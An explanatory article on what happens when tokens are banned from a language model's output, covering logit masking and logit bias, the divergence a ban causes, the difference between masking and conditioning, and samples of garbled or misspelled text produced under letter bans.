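# What happens when tokens are banned from a language model's output

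## What it means to ban a token, and what was first observed

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a special symbol such as the marker that ends a reply, and the model can output only tokens from a fixed list, its vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens; some recent models have more than 260,000. Whoever runs the model can ban any of these tokens when the next token is being chosen, and the model then continues with a different one. This requires no retraining and no change to the prompt. It also guarantees that the banned token won't appear, whereas a model may not follow an instruction in the prompt.

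When a token is banned, the model may use a synonym that nobody notices. But people who ban tokens have also seen models produce gibberish or endless repetition, and occasionally unrequested profanity or computer code. All of these results come from the same simple calculation, repeated at every token.

### How a model picks its next token

Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities: it raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. For a token *v* with logit *z(v)*,

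p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w)),

where the sum runs over every token *w* in the vocabulary. A lead of one point in logits makes a token about 2.7 times as probable as its rival. No probability ever comes out at exactly zero, so even an absurd continuation keeps some tiny chance. The many tokens with very low probability at a given step make up the tail.

The two basic ways to choose from these probabilities are greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and sampling, which draws at random, so that a token with a probability of 10% comes up about one time in ten. OpenRouter's *Parameters*, the documentation of a service that passes requests to models from many companies, describes the usual adjustments to sampling. Temperature raises or lowers the chance of drawing less likely tokens. Top-p keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. The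 model then adds the chosen token to the text and computes a new set of logits from the longer text, so one changed choice can alter everything after it.

### What a ban does to the probabilities

A ban changes the logits before the softmax is applied. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2026), which uses bans as a stress test for models, writes the ban as a mask that is added to the logits. The mask has one number per token, zero for allowed tokens and minus infinity for banned ones. Since *e* to the power of minus infinity is zero, a banned token has zero probability. The allowed tokens keep their numerators in the softmax, but the denominator now sums over them alone, as the formula in *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) shows. If the banned tokens together had probability *m* before the ban (the banned mass), the probability of each allowed token is divided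 by 1 − *m*.

In an invented example with a vocabulary of five tokens, the text so far is "The soup was", and the operator bans " hot". The last column shows a milder step, which subtracts 2 from the logit of " hot", so the token can still be chosen.

| Token | Logit | No ban | " hot" banned | " hot" lowered by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " hot" | 3 | 64.1% | 0% | 19.5% |
| " good" | 2 | 23.6% | 65.7% | 52.9% |
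| " cold" | 1 | 8.7% | 24.2% | 19.5% |
| " thin" | 0 | 3.2% | 8.9% | 7.2% |
| " purple" | −2 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 1.0% |

The ban removes 64.1% of the probability, so each remaining token becomes about 2.8 times as likely as before. Their relative probabilities don't change, so " good" is still 2.7 times as probable as " cold". The calculation doesn't favor words that mean roughly the same as "hot". If " good" and " cold" are sensible replacements, that's because the model already gave them high probabilities, and the probability of " purple" increases by the same factor as theirs.

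With " hot" banned, greedy decoding would write " good". If the operator had banned " cold" instead, it would still have written " hot", because a ban affects greedy decoding only at steps where the banned token would have come first. Sampling is more sensitive to bans. With top-p at 90%, the unbanned model draws from " hot", " good" and " cold". If the operator applies the ban on " hot" before the top-p cutoff, the model draws from " good", " cold" and " thin", so it can now choose " thin", which top-p had excluded.

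The ban also works one step at a time, removing a token without checking whether the allowed ones lead to a good continuation. *Attention Meets Reachability* shows formally that sampling from the model's own distribution over texts that obey a rule requires weighting each candidate token by the chance that the model will go on to complete the text within the rule. A mask blocks tokens without applying this weighting.

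### Logit bias, and why one word needs several entries

Developers who reach a model over the internet usually can't change its logits directly, but some providers let them adjust the logits through a setting called logit bias. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's interfaces, describes the setting as a list of token numbers, each with a value from −100 to 100 that the system adds to the token's logit before sampling. A bias of *b* multiplies a token's odds against all the others by *e* to the power of *b*. This factor is about 0.14 at −2 and roughly 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ at −100. A bias of −100 is therefore a ban in practice, though the token's probability stays above zero.

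Latitude, the company that makes the text adventure game AI Dungeon, tested logit bias on GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. In Latitude's *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, the model answers a question about the capital of France, and the token " Paris" has a probability of 41%. A bias of −1 lowered this to 20.1%, close to the 20.6% that the softmax formula gives, and " Paris" still ranked first, ahead of the fragment " par" at 17.9%. With a bias of −10, the model instead wrote " paris" in lower case, which GPT-3 builds from the tokens " par" and "is". When Latitude lowered " par" as well, the answer became "France is a country".

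The main practical difficulty, already present in that small experiment, is that people want to ban words but the setting works on tokens. In most vocabularies, a word with a space before it is a different token from the same word without one, and the capitalized word is different again. OpenAI's help pages illustrated this with the phrase "Once upon a", which GPT-3.5 Turbo would nearly always continue with " time". Blocking the word took two entries at −100, token 2435 for "time" and token 640 for " time". The model then continued with "midnight dreary, while I pondered, weak and weary", from the opening of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

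The result was slightly lucky, because the phrase has a second famous continuation. In the current version of the page, OpenAI also warns that the word can still appear with different capitalisation or as a sequence of other tokens, that token numbers differ from model to model, and that some words have no single token to ban. Penalising a fragment of such a word can affect every other word that shares the fragment.

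How far a ban spreads depends on how the operator translates words into tokens. *Don't Say It!* (2026) reports on language models playing the party game Taboo in Italian, where the player has to convey a word without using certain others. One method it tested bans every token that matches the stem of a forbidden word. Over 194 items, this banned an average of 469 tokens per item from a vocabulary of 262,145. But for the exclamation *accipicchia*, the forbidden list included the phrase *per la miseria*. The software extracted *per* ("for") and *la* ("the") as forbidden stems, and the ban grew to 2,171 tokens, many of them unrelated words that began with the same letters. Although this is under 1% of the vocabulary, it is hard to write more than a sentence or two of Italian without *per* and *la*, so at many steps the banned tokens must have held a far larger share of the probability than their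 number suggests.

### Who bans tokens, and why

AI Dungeon was an early and very public case. Its developer, Latitude, let players list words they didn't want in their stories, such as "suddenly", which players had learned to associate with their character getting killed. The system searched GPT-3's vocabulary for each listed word, ignoring capitals, and set the logit bias of every single-token form to −100. "Suddenly" had three such forms: " suddenly", " Suddenly" and "Suddenly". For words GPT-3 assembles from several tokens, the system lowered the bias of the first token, and Latitude acknowledged that this could also block acceptable but rare words. A "safe mode" applied the same method to Latitude's own lists of inappropriate words, some banned everywhere and others only in certain kinds of play.

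Banning tokens can also help writers follow an arbitrary rule, such as never using the letter "e". Writers have long set themselves such rules, and Ernest Vincent Wright followed this one throughout his novel *Gadsby*. *Most Language Models can be Poets too* (Roush, Basu and colleagues, 2022) presented a writing assistant that enforces such rules by filtering a model's vocabulary before each token. It had 21 filters that users could combine freely, including ones for letters, syllable counts, metre and rhyme. Some of these filters remove a very large part of the vocabulary. Banning "e", the most common letter in English, removes far more tokens than blacklisting a few swear words.

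More recently, people have used bans to remove phrases that make prose sound machine-written. The software developer Schmalbach, in *I Tried to Make AI Writing Sound Human by Banning AI Words*, used logit bias to ban words that are unusually common in AI text. Such lists can run to thousands of phrases. A developer posting on Google's forum as O_P, in *We need a logit_bias parameter*, asked for the setting in Google's Gemini models partly to keep out clichés. O_P also wanted the opposite, to force a model to answer only yes or no, which amounts to banning nearly everything else.

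### Where the setting still works

Many of the best-known models no longer offer logit bias. In July 2026 Schmalbach sent test requests to nine OpenAI models, from GPT-5.2 Chat to the three versions of GPT-5.6, and all nine returned an error because they did not support the parameter. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, had already listed logit bias in 2025, along with temperature and top-p, among the settings that do not work with reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before answering). One GPT-5 model accepted logit bias, according to a user's trials in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, but OpenAI has since retired that model.

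Schmalbach's tests predate GPT-6. OpenAI's reference page for the same interface now lists GPT-6 models and still describes logit bias, but it includes a general warning that support varies, particularly for newer reasoning models. A given model may therefore not accept the setting even though the documentation describes it.

Anthropic's own interface for its Claude models has no such parameter, as Schmalbach also noted. Anthropic has a second interface for developers who want to reuse code written for OpenAI, but *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists logit bias there as "Ignored". The interface accepts a request that contains a ban without returning an error, then ignores the ban, which seems more likely to mislead developers than rejecting the request would.

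The setting is much easier to find on OpenRouter. Schmalbach searched on July 29, 2026 and found 115 models that listed it, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K3, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's older GPT-4o. But the listing was unreliable. One host of a Qwen model advertised support and rejected every request that contained a bias, while a host of GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, accepted a value of −100 and ignored it. Schmalbach eventually restricted requests to a single host and tested it with a trial ban before trusting any results. Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can avoid this problem by writing the mask into the decoding code, as Kamijo and colleagues did.

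AI Dungeon has dropped its Banned Words feature. Its article *What happened to Banned Words?* cites the spread of models that don't support logit bias and the mismatch between words and tokens as reasons. A player who banned "car" might still see "Car" and also lose "cartoon". Players now write instructions to the model in plain language.

Outsiders can properly study bans only on models whose logits they can alter, which in practice means models with downloadable weights and some older commercial ones. For the most part, only the makers of the strongest closed models can test how those models would behave under a ban.

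### The 2022 observation

Roush and colleagues first described the bad outcomes together in the discussion section of their paper on the writing assistant. They write that models with filtered vocabularies behave quite differently from unaltered ones, and they list five kinds of undesirable output they had seen: total gibberish, repetitive text, potentially personally identifying information, profanity, and computer code. They attribute this to the filters removing many tokens that the model would probably have chosen, and add that the risk rises with the number of tokens filtered and their probability.

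This is an informal observation. The paper gives no counts for any of the five, no sample outputs and no record of which filters or prompts produced them. It also doesn't compare them with the same models' unfiltered output, which matters because a model of that period could produce repetitive or garbled text without any filter. No curve or table supports the claim that the risk grows with the number and probability of banned tokens. The paper's only experiment instead measures how well GPT-2 predicts books written without the letter "e" and how often it breaks that rule.

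The models were small and old even by the standards of 2022. The experiment used GPT-2-medium, and the paper's illustration of the tool shows a reduced version of GPT-2. Roush and colleagues write that it would be interesting to try the technique on larger models such as GPT-3. Unlike today's chat models, neither GPT-2 model was further trained to follow instructions, so current models may not fail in the same ways or as easily.

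Roush and colleagues also report, just as informally, that filtered models can do very well. Their abstract states that most language models write compelling text even under significant constraints, and elsewhere in the paper they say that one can expect coherent output from GPT-2 with every word containing "e" banned, the letter "a" compulsory and short tokens excluded. Both reports can be true. A heavy filter might leave plenty of good continuations at most steps but almost none at a few, and a single bad step can derail the text that follows. The paper has no measurements of how often this happens, and Roush and colleagues called for a more exhaustive analysis of the properties of altered vocabularies.

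## Why the effect grows with the number and probability of banned tokens

Roush and colleagues remark that filtered models misbehave more when the filter removes more tokens or more probable ones, but they give no data for this. The softmax formula lets us calculate exactly how much a ban changes the model's probabilities, but we can't tell from that calculation alone whether the text gets worse as a result.

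### The change at a single step

With a banned mass of *m*, an allowed token's probability rises from *p* to *p*/(1 − *m*), as the previous section showed. The usual measure of how far one distribution has moved from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, take the logarithm of each token's new probability over its old one, and average these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights. After a ban the ratio is 1/(1 − *m*) for every token that can still appear, so the average is simply

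D = −log₂(1 − m) bits.

One bit means that every allowed token has become twice as likely.

*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same expression and describes a procedure that produces tokens with exactly the same probabilities as masking. The procedure draws tokens from the unrestricted model, discarding any that break the rule, until it draws an allowed one. This takes 1/(1 − *m*) draws on average.

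| Banned mass *m* | Allowed tokens become likelier by | Divergence | An allowed token at 0.1% rises to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 0.15 bits | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1 bit | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 10 times | 3.32 bits | 1% |
| 0.99 | 100 times | 6.64 bits | 10% |

The effect grows much faster when the banned tokens already hold most of the probability. Raising their total probability from 0.1 to 0.5 adds less than one bit, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds over three. At 0.99, an allowed word that the model would have written once in a thousand tries comes up once in ten.

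A large divergence can be harmless, because it measures how much the ban changes the distribution, while the quality of the output depends on which tokens are left. The developer who wanted Gemini to answer only yes or no was asking to ban almost every token. If a model would have opened with "Yes" or "No" only 5% of the time, preferring "Well" or "That depends", the ban moves the distribution by 4.3 bits and still produces a good answer.

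### Why a long list matters

The number of banned tokens doesn't appear in the formula, either. One banned token with a probability of 0.9 and a thousand banned tokens with a total probability of 0.9 both move the distribution by 3.32 bits and make the remaining tokens ten times as likely. If only one step mattered, the length of the list would be irrelevant once we knew *m*.

A single token rarely has a probability of 0.9 at more than a few steps of a text, while a list of a thousand tokens will include something plausible at far more steps. In text that the unrestricted model writes by sampling, the average total probability of the banned tokens per step equals the expected share of tokens that are on the list. Banning "suddenly", a word that annoyed AI Dungeon players, therefore has a tiny average effect, while banning every token that contains an "e" has a large one.

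A long list is also more likely to remove the good substitutes. In the soup example, banning " hot" raised " purple" from 0.4% to 1.2%. Banning " good" as well raises " purple" to 3.5% and the divergence from 1.5 to 3.0 bits. Banning " cold" too raises the divergence to 4.8 bits and leaves only " thin" and " purple", and the model picks " purple" about one time in eight. Real lists often do this, since someone who wants to keep a subject out of a text will naturally list the synonyms along with the obvious word.

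### Adding up over a text

For a whole text, the divergence between the masked model and the original is the sum of −log₂(1 − *m*) over all steps, averaged over the texts that the masked model writes. If the banned mass *m* is 0.1 at every step, the divergence for a 200-token reply is 200 × 0.152, or about 30 bits.

Thirty bits means that the unrestricted model would produce a 200-token reply free of banned tokens only about once in 1.4 billion attempts, even though it had a 90% chance of choosing an allowed token at each step. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) makes the same calculation for any rule that each token has some fixed chance of breaking. It calls such rules dense, because the chance of breaking them somewhere approaches certainty as the text gets longer. A masked model never breaks the rule, so everything it writes under a dense rule is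 text that the original model would almost never have produced in full.

The same average banned mass can produce very different totals, however. Suppose that a list has no effect at 180 of the 200 steps but holds 99% of the probability at the other 20. The average mass is still about 0.1, yet the total is 133 bits, more than four times as much. Removing 10% of the probability at every step leaves most of the model's likeliest tokens available, but at these 20 steps the model must choose from tokens that together held only 1%.

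The uneven case may be the more realistic one. Lipkin and colleagues computed the exact divergence at each step while Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, wrote strings to match more than 400 specified patterns under a mask. The divergence was small at most steps and large at a few. Matching patterns is quite different from writing prose without certain words, so prose may not show the same unevenness, but the result is consistent with the suggestion that a heavily filtered model can write well for a while and then suddenly fail.

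The sum also leaves out the dependence between steps. Once the ban has forced a token, the model computes its next logits from text it probably would not have written, which can raise or lower the banned mass at the next step. A synonym may lead back to the sentence the model would have written anyway, with almost no further effect from the ban, or it may lead to a point where every good continuation needs a banned token.

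Lipkin and colleagues give an example of the second kind, using a rule that no word may have more than five letters. A masked model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking this rule. The obvious continuation, "age", would make the word too long, so the mask bans it and leaves only improbable tokens that start a new word after "mortg". The mask applied the rule correctly at every step, but the trouble began at least one token before the probability of banned tokens jumped.

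### Greedy decoding works differently

All of this assumes that the model samples. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable allowed token, so the banned mass can be a poor guide to a ban's effect. If an allowed token has a probability of 30% and hundreds of banned tokens share the other 70%, none with more than 1%, the ban removes most of the probability without changing the output. Banning only the leading token would remove just 30%, but the model would have to write something else.

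Under greedy decoding, the number and probability of banned tokens still matter, but for different reasons. More probable tokens rank first more often, so banning them changes the choice at more steps. A longer list is also more likely to include the second- and third-ranked tokens, which pushes the choice further down the ranking. The natural measure is how much less likely the forced token was than the preferred one, which Kamijo and colleagues call injected surprisal and use to grade the severity of their tests. Greedy decoding picks a token from the tail only when every token above the tail is banned, which gives it some protection that sampling lacks, but a forced choice can still lead to a bad context.

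### Rejecting a token and rejecting a text

One way to enforce a ban is to let the model finish its text, discard it if it contains anything banned, and start over until a clean text appears. This is called conditioning. It preserves the relative probabilities of the clean texts, so one that was twice as likely as another before the ban is still twice as likely afterwards. Masking discards only the banned token and keeps everything before it. The two procedures are identical at a single step, but they can give very different results over a longer text.

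Melcer and colleagues illustrate this with a model that writes two letters, each A or B with equal probability. The operator bans the sequence AA.

| Text | No ban | Conditioning | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| AB | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| BA | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| BB | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Conditioning spreads the probability of AA evenly over the three remaining texts. Under masking, the model still starts with A half the time, since A alone is allowed. It must then write B, so AB receives all of AA's probability.

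In this version, AB was already a reasonable text, so masking does little harm. But suppose the model writes B after A with a probability of only 0.0001. As Melcer and colleagues point out, masking still produces AB half the time, because the model has already generated A before the ban has any effect. Conditioning would produce AB in about one of every 10,000 texts, so masking makes it about 5,000 times as common as it should be.

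The same thing happens when the list contains only single tokens. In OpenAI's example from the previous section, a ban on " time" turned "Once upon a" into a line of Poe. Suppose that a model opens half its stories with "Once upon a" and half with "Long ago", that " time" has a 99% chance of following "Once upon a", and that it never appears elsewhere. With " time" banned, conditioning would reduce the share of stories that open with "Once upon a" to about 1%. Masking keeps that share at 50%, and all of those stories must continue with tokens that together had only a 1% chance of coming next.

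An appendix by Lipkin and colleagues gives the general rule. Let *G* be the probability that the unrestricted model writes a text with nothing banned in it, and let *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on be the banned mass at each step of some clean text. Then

masked probability / conditioned probability = G / [(1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)(1 − m₃)…].

For AB, *G* is 3/4 and the banned mass is zero at the first step and 1/2 at the second. The ratio is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, which matches the table (1/2 against 1/3). For BA, the ban never removes anything, so the ratio is 0.75.

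Since *G* is the same for every text, the ratio varies only with the product in the denominator. The smaller the product, the more masking overproduces the text. Masking therefore favors the texts in which the model gave banned tokens the most probability and had to choose from the remaining tokens. This is probably the least obvious reason why bans can produce strange output. It gets worse with length, because each additional step where banned tokens have high probability multiplies the ratio again.

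### When the two procedures agree

*Attention Meets Reachability* proves that masking and conditioning give the same probabilities at a step exactly when every allowed token is equally likely to lead to a text that obeys the rule if the model continues without a mask. It also bounds how far the two distributions can differ. If the safest allowed token is at most twice as likely as the riskiest to lead to such a text, they differ by at most one bit at that step.

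Banning a short list of rare words has little effect. Whatever the model writes next, a word like "suddenly" is unlikely to appear later, so the chance that the text will contain no banned words is close to one for nearly every allowed token. With a list of common words, a banned word is much more likely to appear later, so that chance is no longer close to one.

Melcer and colleagues measured the gap in a simulation small enough to calculate the correct distribution exactly. The simulated model writes three letters, each equally likely to be A, B or C, so there are 27 possible texts. They banned various sets of texts, drew 10,000 samples under each ban, and computed the divergence between the observed frequencies and those that conditioning would give. They don't name the unit of divergence, but the values fit natural logarithms, so multiplying them by 1.44 gives bits.

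| Banned texts | Number banned | Divergence of masking from conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.0014 |
| AAA | 1 | 0.0075 |
| AAA, CCC | 2 | 0.0155 |
| AAA, ACC | 2 | 0.0138 |
| AAA, AAC | 2 | 0.0429 |
| Every text starting with A except AAC | 8 | 0.3836 |
| Every text except AAA and BAA | 25 | 0.0000 |

The gap in the first row is sampling noise, since the procedures are the same when nothing is banned. In most of the other rows, larger bans produce larger gaps. The three bans on two texts all remove the same total probability, but the gap is about three times as large when the banned texts are AAA and AAC. Both start with AA, so a model that has written AA can only finish with B. AAB therefore makes up one in nine outputs, whereas conditioning would give one in 25. In the row with eight banned texts, AAC makes up a third of all outputs instead of one in 19.

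The ban in the last row removes 25 of the 27 texts but causes no measurable gap, because the two remaining texts are in identical positions and masking divides the probability equally between them. (The masking program did hit dead ends and had to step back, which the simulation allowed.) This is the heaviest ban in the table, at about 3.8 bits from the unrestricted model. The distance from the unrestricted model always grows with the total probability of the banned texts. The additional distortion from masking depends on how unevenly the ban affects different beginnings, so a larger ban can cause less of it.

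### The same problem in real models

Most of the evidence from real models comes from a related use of masks, in which a program forces the output to follow a formal grammar, such as the rules for a database query. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the distortion to the mask's failure to weight each candidate token by its chance of leading to a valid text. In effect, masking sets this chance to zero if no valid continuation exists and to one otherwise, however unlikely a valid continuation may be.

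Their demonstration used Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. They asked it for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, which it got right about 90% of the time. Then they applied a grammar that allows only 00000 and the sixteen five-digit strings that start with 1. Eight of the allowed strings end in 1, but the share of correct answers fell to 30%. The model was about equally likely to start with 0 or 1, and whenever it started with 0, the grammar forced it to finish 00000, which is wrong. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the same grammar to a model that gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step. Conditioning would give each of the 17 allowed strings a probability of 1/17, while masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

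Masking and conditioning can produce almost entirely different distributions. In *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured the gap for Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. On strings of 16 balanced brackets, the gap was 0.996. Without the mask, the model would have completed a valid string only about once in ten million attempts, so the mask ruled out nearly everything the model would have written. On small data formats with between 3 and 24 valid outputs, the gap ranged from 0.17 to 0.68.

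On some tasks, this makes the output less accurate. Lipkin and colleagues compared ordinary masked sampling with a method that approximates conditioning, on five tasks with versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The second method raised accuracy from 78% to 90% at writing data in a required format, and from 18% to 53% at translating a description of a goal into a planning language. It raised accuracy slightly on database queries and didn't improve it on designing molecules or matching patterns. Masking still did better than no restriction on all five tasks, which makes sense when an answer in the wrong format counts as a failure.

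A grammar is usually much stricter than a list of unwanted words, so these results don't show how large the gap is for a typical ban list. They do show that the problem occurs outside toy examples and can noticeably reduce accuracy. The obvious remedy is to generate whole texts and discard them until one contains no banned tokens, but this takes 1/*G* attempts on average, or 1.4 billion for the 200-token reply. Computing the exact weights for each token is no easier, because it requires a sum over every possible continuation, so practical methods have to approximate conditioning.

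### What the 2022 experiment measured

The banned-mass formula also explains the results of the one experiment in the paper by Roush and colleagues, and why those results don't bear on their warning about degenerate text. They built a dataset, Lipogram-e, from books written without the letter "e": Wright's *Gadsby*, the English version of Georges Perec's *A Void*, and most of Christian Bök's *Eunoia*, in which each chapter uses only one vowel. They then measured how well GPT-2-medium predicted this text, with and without a filter that bans every token containing an "e". They repeated the test after fine-tuning the model (training it further) on the same kind of text for 5 or 20 passes through the data.

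They measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words that actually come next. A perplexity of 200 means the model did as well, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 200 tokens at each step. The last column of the table isn't in the paper but can be calculated from its figures.

| Model | Perplexity without filter | Perplexity with filter | Implied average banned mass |
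|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | 237.37 | 211.53 | 10.9% |
| Fine-tuned, 5 passes | 78.24 | 77.99 | 0.3% |
| Fine-tuned, 20 passes | 75.58 | 75.10 | 0.6% |

The filter improved the score every time, which the paper's abstract describes as "strictly superior performance" compared with fine-tuning alone. This improvement was guaranteed because none of these books contains a banned token. Every token the model had to predict was allowed, so the filter divided its probability by 1 − *m*, a number below one, which raised it. The filter would have improved the score of any model that gave any probability to tokens containing the letter "e".

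The typical banned mass can be calculated from these figures, because the perplexity with the filter equals the perplexity without it multiplied by the geometric mean of 1 − *m*. For plain GPT-2, the ratio of the two perplexities is 0.891, so the typical banned mass is about 11%. This comes to 0.17 bits per token, or 33 bits over 200 tokens, close to the invented example with *m* at 0.1.

Fine-tuning reduced the total probability of the banned tokens to well under 1%. The model had learned from the training text to avoid "e" almost completely, so the filter had very little to remove. The vocabulary and the list of banned tokens were the same in all three cases, so the effect of a ban depends heavily on how much probability the model gives the banned tokens before filtering.

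Roush and colleagues also report how often each unfiltered model violated the constraint: 28.2% for plain GPT-2, 0.5% after 5 passes and 0.3% after 20. The first figure is hard to reconcile with a banned mass of 11%, and they don't explain how they counted errors. They may have counted the steps at which the model's top choice contained an "e", since a token can rank first with a fairly modest probability.

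The experiment doesn't measure what a filtered model writes. When perplexity is measured, the model predicts each token from the real text before it, so it never has to continue from its own forced choices. The real text also came from authors who could plan ahead. Wright could drop a sentence as soon as he saw that it would need the word "the", and start again. A masked GPT-2 would have written the sentence up to that point and then switched to another token, so the banned mass in its own writing would probably have been higher than 11%.

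## How a ban produces gibberish: word fragments, look-alike letters and rare tokens

Roush and colleagues printed no examples of the gibberish they saw, but other researchers have since published samples of what models write under a ban. The samples include words that go wrong halfway through, misspellings that avoid a forbidden letter, and stray characters from unrelated scripts. These errors have different causes, though one ban can trigger several of them.

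### Words that go wrong halfway

Some words have no single token to ban, because the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits them into pieces. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush et al., 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which can split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning "cat" also blocks every other word that begins with that token, including "cat" itself. If "atonic" is banned instead, the model can still write "cat" where it would have written "catatonic", and must then stop there or add a different ending.

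A model can also produce the banned word from other tokens, as it did with "paris" in Latitude's test. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) gives the example of "medical_billing", which a model can build from "med", "ical" and "_billing". According to the paper, such unusual splits have negligible probability for familiar strings, because the model strongly favors the usual one. But once a ban removes the usual split, an unusual one can become one of the likelier options left.

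An unusual split probably does little harm if the tokens still spell the right word. In a test from *Broken Tokens?* (2025), Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct read Chinese text split into single characters instead of its usual tokens. Its score fell only from 77.8 to 74.2 on general knowledge and from 78.8 to 76.8 on math problems. This evidence is indirect because the test changed the model's input rather than restricting its output.

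Bans do much more damage when the pieces no longer form a word. Kamijo and colleagues measured this in a side experiment. Their main stress test bans the model's own top candidates, rather than a fixed list, and only where the model is about to start a new word. The side experiment banned the top two candidates only in mid-word, on 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math questions. Accuracy fell to between 1% and 5% in all four model families. Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, scored 1% with mid-word bans and 81% with word-start bans, even though the word-start bans had a much higher average injected surprisal.

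The difference makes sense because a model that can't write "total" can often write "sum" instead. Once it has written "multipl", though, only a few endings make a word, and this ban removes the best two. Kamijo and colleagues write that masking at every piece forces models into invalid byte sequences or repeated fragments, but they show no output from the mid-word runs.

Part of the collapse may have another cause. The paper identifies word starts by a marker that tokenizers attach to tokens, and notes that this method can miss numerals. If digits counted as mid-word steps, the ban would have replaced correct digits with wrong ones, ruining math answers without breaking any words. An ordinary ban list is much milder, because it rarely covers the top two candidates at every mid-word step.

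A translation experiment compares banning pieces with banning whole words more directly. In *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023) had a model translate 50 English sentences into Czech. They listed nearly all the words it had used, except very common ones, and had it translate the sentences again without them. One filter rejected a candidate translation as soon as it contained any piece of a listed word. The other rejected it only once all the pieces of a word had appeared in order. At the strictest setting, both kept out more than 90% of the listed words. On COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, the unrestricted translations scored 0.60, the whole-word filter 0.06 and the piece filter −0.34. Both filters produced poor translations, as expected with so many words banned, but the piece filter was clearly worse. At milder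 settings, their scores were much closer.

A ban can break a single character. Computers usually store text as UTF-8, which uses one byte for each basic English letter and two or more for any other character. Many tokenizers can split a multi-byte character into several tokens. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) gives an extreme example, the "multiocular O", a letter from a single 15th-century manuscript that takes three single-byte tokens. None of the three is a valid character alone, so if the model writes the first and a filter blocks the second, the result is not valid text. *UTF-8 Plumbing* also found that Synchromesh and SynCode, two tools that force output to follow a grammar, had problems when the grammar included emojis or mathematical symbols.

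Exempting these fragments from the ban creates a smaller problem. *CHERRY* (2026) describes a system that bans whole scripts, such as everything outside the Latin alphabet, but never bans byte fragments, digits, spaces or code symbols. In a test that allowed only Latin script, the only unwanted output was byte fragments.

### Misspellings that get past the ban

A ban on a letter removes every token that contains it but leaves most of the pieces of the forbidden words. The clearest samples of the resulting text come from Melcer and colleagues, who gave 25 prompts to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Each prompt combined one of five tasks (write a story, describe elephants, explain how to tie a tie, critique the Mona Lisa or summarize the history of artificial intelligence) with an instruction to avoid one of the five vowels.

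For every prompt, they generated up to 200 tokens in four ways: with no restriction beyond the instruction, with an ordinary mask on the forbidden letter, with a method that restarts the whole text after each violation without repeating earlier failures, and with their own method, which backtracks only part of the way.

Four AI researchers not otherwise directly involved in the evaluation each rated 25 texts without being told which method had produced them. They scored quality from 1 to 5, regardless of whether the text obeyed the rule. They also scored how well it followed the rule's intent, from 1 to 3, giving low marks for dropped letters, needless accents, look-alike characters or a switch to another language. A text that contained the forbidden letter automatically got 1 for intent.

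| Method | Quality (1–5) | Intent (1–3) | Model calls per token of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Mask | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1 |
| Starting again | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |
| Partial backtracking | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.2 |

All 25 unrestricted texts contained the forbidden letter despite the instruction. The mask kept the letter out but lowered quality by more than a point. The method that starts again often reached its limit of 2,000 model calls after a few words (one set of tie instructions consists only of "To create"), so its low score is mostly due to unfinished text.

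The masked story without "E" opens normally, "In a quaint, old-world town", but soon introduces a "cobblep" who "dwlt with his donk mulk", and by the end few words are intact. In the tie instructions without "I", "inches" becomes "unches". The critique without "A" places the Mona Lisa in "Fránce". The critique without "E" uses foreign words such as "ojo", Spanish for "eye". The history of AI without "U" uses Russian for "computer science" and spells Alan Turing's surname in Cyrillic.

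A model can also use Cyrillic to get around the ban less visibly. The Cyrillic "а" looks the same as the Latin "a" but has a different code, so a filter that searches for the Latin letter lets it through. The masked history of AI without "A" contained Cyrillic characters too, and Melcer and colleagues highlighted such look-alikes so that the raters wouldn't miss them.

The mask allows these spellings because it checks tokens only for the forbidden letter. Neither "dw" nor "lt" contains an "e", so "dwlt" gets through. A person would replace "dwelt" with "was living", but the masked model can't take back the "dw", as with "mortg" in the earlier example from Lipkin and colleagues. Each misspelled word probably makes further misspellings more likely, which would explain why the story without "E" gets steadily worse.

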